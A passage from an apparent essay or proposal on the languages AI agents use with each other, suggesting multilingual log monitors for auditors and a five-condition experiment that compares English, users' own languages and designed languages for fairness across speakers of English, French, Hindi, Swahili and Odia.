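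Developers could also make monitors work in more languages rather than make agents use fewer. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier that is meant to cover 100 languages and was trained on 13 that represent groups of similar languages. If this works for agents' logs, each auditor could have a monitor for her own language without agents having to change theirs.

### Comparing a neutral language with better support for existing ones

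Wang and Wen's toy-language test would compare only two models. To find out whether a common language is fairer to people, researchers would need users and auditors with different mother tongues. They could recruit speakers of English, French, Hindi, Swahili and Odia, have them write their own requests, and give the same kinds of jobs to pairs of agents under five conditions:

| Language between the agents | What the condition would test |
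|---|---|
| The users' own languages, with direct translation where they differ | Whether a pivot is needed |
| English | How much any pivot helps |
| English, with extra money for the weakest tokenizers and translators | Whether the cost of a new language would be better spent here |
| A designed language with mostly European roots | Whether regular grammar and familiar words help everyone |
| A designed language with roots from many families | What a more neutral vocabulary costs |

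The third condition should receive as much money and computing power as each designed language. Otherwise a new language might perform better only because it came with funding for a good Odia translator.

For each group of speakers, the researchers would record how many jobs succeeded and what they cost, including translation. Auditors would then look for planted faults, such as a hidden booking fee, in logs translated into their own languages. English-speaking auditors would read the English logs directly. Some of the faults should be planted in the translations, to show how often auditors notice a misleading translation.

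The size of the gap between groups is not enough to decide which condition is fairest. Suppose that with English, agents complete 95% of jobs for English speakers and 80% for Odia speakers. A designed language that gave both groups 78% would close the gap but leave everyone worse off. One that gave them 88% and 86% would raise the rate for Odia speakers by six points and lower it for English speakers by seven, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that trade. But if better tokenizers and translators brought Odia speakers to 90% with English while English speakers stayed at 95%, a designed language would be hard to defend on grounds of fairness, even if it left a smaller gap.
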